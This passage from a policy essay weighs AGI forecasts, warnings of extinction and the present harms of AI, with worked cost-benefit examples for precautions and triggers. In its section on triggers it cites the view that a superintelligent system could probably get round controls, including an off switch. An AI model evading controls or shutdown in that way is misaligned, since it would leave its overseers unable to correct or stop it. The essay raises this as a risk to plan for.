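| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
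| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was a decrease, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

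This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants could give every harm a high rating, so they didn't have to choose between harms the way a parliament must choose which bills to debate. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or what regulators look at.

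There is less evidence on legislators, but it supports the same conclusion. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in US states with research papers on people's use of computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports. None discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals, which 48% of the papers covered. Counting topics is a crude measure of attention, but these committees were clearly not preoccupied with science-fiction scenarios.

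Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find little support for the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harms but might do little to prevent extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check the paper's examples.

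Thorstad has a stronger example, because in this case donations did shift. He writes that the singularity hypothesis helped move them from global health to preventing catastrophes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophes are and how much the donations reduce the risk, so judging this criticism requires a forecast. Groups working on AI's present harms, meanwhile, kept their donors. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction had filled the news, compared with $0.57 million in 2021.

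Campaigners who talk about extinction may mainly be hurting their own cause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential.

### Who gains from the forecast?

Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make present harms look small and to suggest that only they can control the technology. In March 2023, he notes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning of extinction and moments later praised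 voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

The sequence suggests a link but doesn't show that the warning caused the praise. Kayser-Bril himself says the strategy is new, since tobacco companies played down the dangers of their products and even the nuclear industry never advertised its worst case. Swoboda and colleagues use the tobacco comparison to argue instead that executives dominate policy debates because they are rich and powerful, whatever they say about risk. They add that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. A company can also both believe its warnings and profit from them.

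Anthropic's preparations to sell shares show how hard it is to separate warnings about AI from promotion of it. According to Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors could read that as a danger or as a reason to buy.

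Such forecasts can attract the money that helps them come true. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of all-powerful AI also encourages countries to race each other to build it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and would also have caused the alarm. They are probably right about 2023, when funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. The effect of later forecasts by the people who were raising the money is harder to dismiss.

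Suppose AGI would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that each percentage point in the most widely quoted forecast attracts enough investment to raise that chance by 0.3 points. A published forecast of 50% then raises the true chance to 35%, so the forecaster has made AGI more likely but is still overconfident by 15 points. The only accurate forecast is about 29%, because 20 + 0.3 × 29 is about 29. This invented example shows why AGI's arrival in 2030 would not fully vindicate someone who had spent years persuading investors that it was coming.

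Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts can also reduce investment or make people complacent, and that a shared expectation can help governments and researchers coordinate work on safety. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI down, its forecast would then appear wrong.

### When the date passes

Someone who announces that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and is wrong will find it harder to be taken seriously in 2030, and so may more careful people with similar worries. A modest forecast only partly prevents this, because audiences tend to remember the date and forget the probability, which a title like "AI 2027" encourages.

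A serious risk can go years without materializing. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without it. A forecaster who correctly gives that 10% estimate every year will therefore probably seem alarmist by the end of the fifth.

Confident denials can damage credibility too. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses him of having found further progress implausible at every stage since about 2019, when the best-known language model was GPT-2. The letter is angry, written after Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate, and is not a fair summary of Pinker's views. Still, sceptics lose credibility when AI repeatedly exceeds the limits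 they predict, just as enthusiasts do when their forecast dates repeatedly pass without the predicted event.

False alarms can also lead to bad policies that last. Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but he fears that panic about self-improvement will lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. He also fears they will treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, even though researchers have long used AI this way. He compares this to parts of the climate movement, which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

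### The cost of false calm

The AAAI panel asked for attention to practical problems, but its members were also sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The group that studied the question suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and that scientists were comfortable about them. Selman, one of the panel's chairs, says in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about five years later. Progress seemed to be accelerating, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. He notes that researchers had not predicted this success of neural networks, and that many had moved away from the method.

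The panel may have been right about the probability in 2009. But it recommended reassurance when some of its own members thought that researchers still had to define an "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely one was. This was a mistake, because the panel could not know that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely before working out what the term meant.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, disagrees with *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is sound, but a risk can deserve attention without justifying every measure against it.

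Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. One precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the chance by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. Another costs $150 billion, mostly in delayed medicines and lost growth, and halves the chance.

| | Cheap precaution | Expensive precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | $150 billion |
| Reduction in the chance of disaster | from 10% to 9% | from 10% to 5% |
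| Expected saving | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above | 2% | 30% |

If the probability is 10%, the government should take the cheap precaution and reject the expensive one. It would make the same decision at 3% or 25%, so two advisers with those estimates have no reason to argue about them. But someone who insists on 60% would wrongly take the expensive precaution too, and someone who insists on zero would wrongly reject the cheap one.

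Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would cost $10,000 billion, the expensive precaution is worth taking at any chance above 3%. But people disagree about what figure to put on human extinction. Sarma and colleagues warn that a planner can justify almost any spending by pointing to a large enough catastrophe. They add that the losses from too much caution are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. A partial safeguard is to ask how much a measure would reduce the risk, which campaigners often leave vague.

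In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, look for measures with little downside if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They were responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Fist and Khan recommend preparing now in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Preparing has much less downside than slowing down, which could delay new treatments for disease.

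### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners can prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would require things that nobody has ready. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with measures that help on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, and say openly which other measures make sense only if AGI is near.

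They also suggest tying different decisions to different evidence:

- Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before companies release it.
- Support for research should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it with every new forecast is wasteful.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments need to set up the retraining and unemployment schemes years earlier.

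Proposed observable triggers for reassessing long timelines include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026, but METR's time horizons and Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest that both were close enough to plan for.

Tying the expensive precaution above to a trigger can make it worthwhile. Suppose a warning sign would appear in 80% of the futures that lead to disaster and in 10% of the others. The sign would then have a 17% chance of appearing, and its appearance would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 47%. A government that waits for the sign before acting can expect to spend $25.5 billion and save $40 billion, while one that acts immediately spends $150 billion to save an expected $50 billion. Acting on the sign would be right even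 though it would be a false alarm more than half the time.

This works only if the precaution is still effective when the sign appears. If waiting meant that it cut the risk by a quarter instead of a half, the expected saving would fall to $20 billion, less than the cost. Swoboda and colleagues think people have a much better chance of intervening before superintelligence exists than after, since a superintelligent system could probably get round controls, including an off switch. A useful trigger therefore has to come early, with a response already prepared.

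Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and many other supposed milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what each milestone means once AI reaches it. But a trigger that doesn't require anyone to act is easy to ignore. A sensible compromise would be to commit in advance to a review, with a named official and a deadline, and decide on the response then.

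### Resilience, and plans for both cases

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, prefer resilience to measures designed around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that aren't prevented. Their proposals include reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences such as computer security. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

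Many resilience measures are worth taking whatever one thinks about timelines. A hospital with better computer security is safer from criminals using today's AI and from more advanced AI. But resilience depends on having time to recover and learn, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that with a superintelligent AI people would probably get only one chance. Someone who gives an explosion even a 5% chance therefore needs some plans for prevention too. Such plans could concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, but that danger then has to be weighed against the risk of an explosion and doesn't rule the plans out by itself.

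Zvi Mowshowitz asks for plans that would work if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and that would also work, or at least have a fallback, if it didn't. Few institutions could fully meet this standard. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposals would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right, and Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

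His demand is practical, though, as a way of dividing resources. A foundation with a ten-year budget for AI safety could fund some projects that will produce results within six months and others that train people for a decade. If it spent everything preparing for 2027, it would have nothing left for 2030, when the danger might be greater. A household can similarly keep some savings within reach while continuing to pay into a pension.

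### Does it matter whether progress explodes?

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than people think. In about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, without anything most people would call an explosion. At that steady pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and then to raise most of the problems people associate with an explosion.

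He also doubts that slowing down would help if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay its start from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe governments could stop AI development altogether. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

Smith is right that many problems don't depend on AI progress accelerating. Displaced workers need help whether they lost their jobs to steady progress or a sudden jump, and an AI that helps terrorists design a virus is dangerous either way. Governments can start work on these problems without an opinion about the returns to research.

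The best answer to Smith is that the pace of a takeoff determines how often people can correct their mistakes. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a rule, enforce it and see what went wrong. It can do this five times in a ten-year takeoff, but can't finish once in a one-year takeoff. For the same reason, a delay from 2028 to 2030 helps more than Smith allows, because it roughly doubles the time to prepare. Governments could also apply most of the slowdown at the stage when AI begins to take over research, when each extra month might matter most.

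Faster progress also makes it harder for outsiders to see what is happening. If a company releases its models six months after finishing them, the public is six months behind. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would put the public behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace, and any government relying on public models would be reacting to a system the company had long since replaced.
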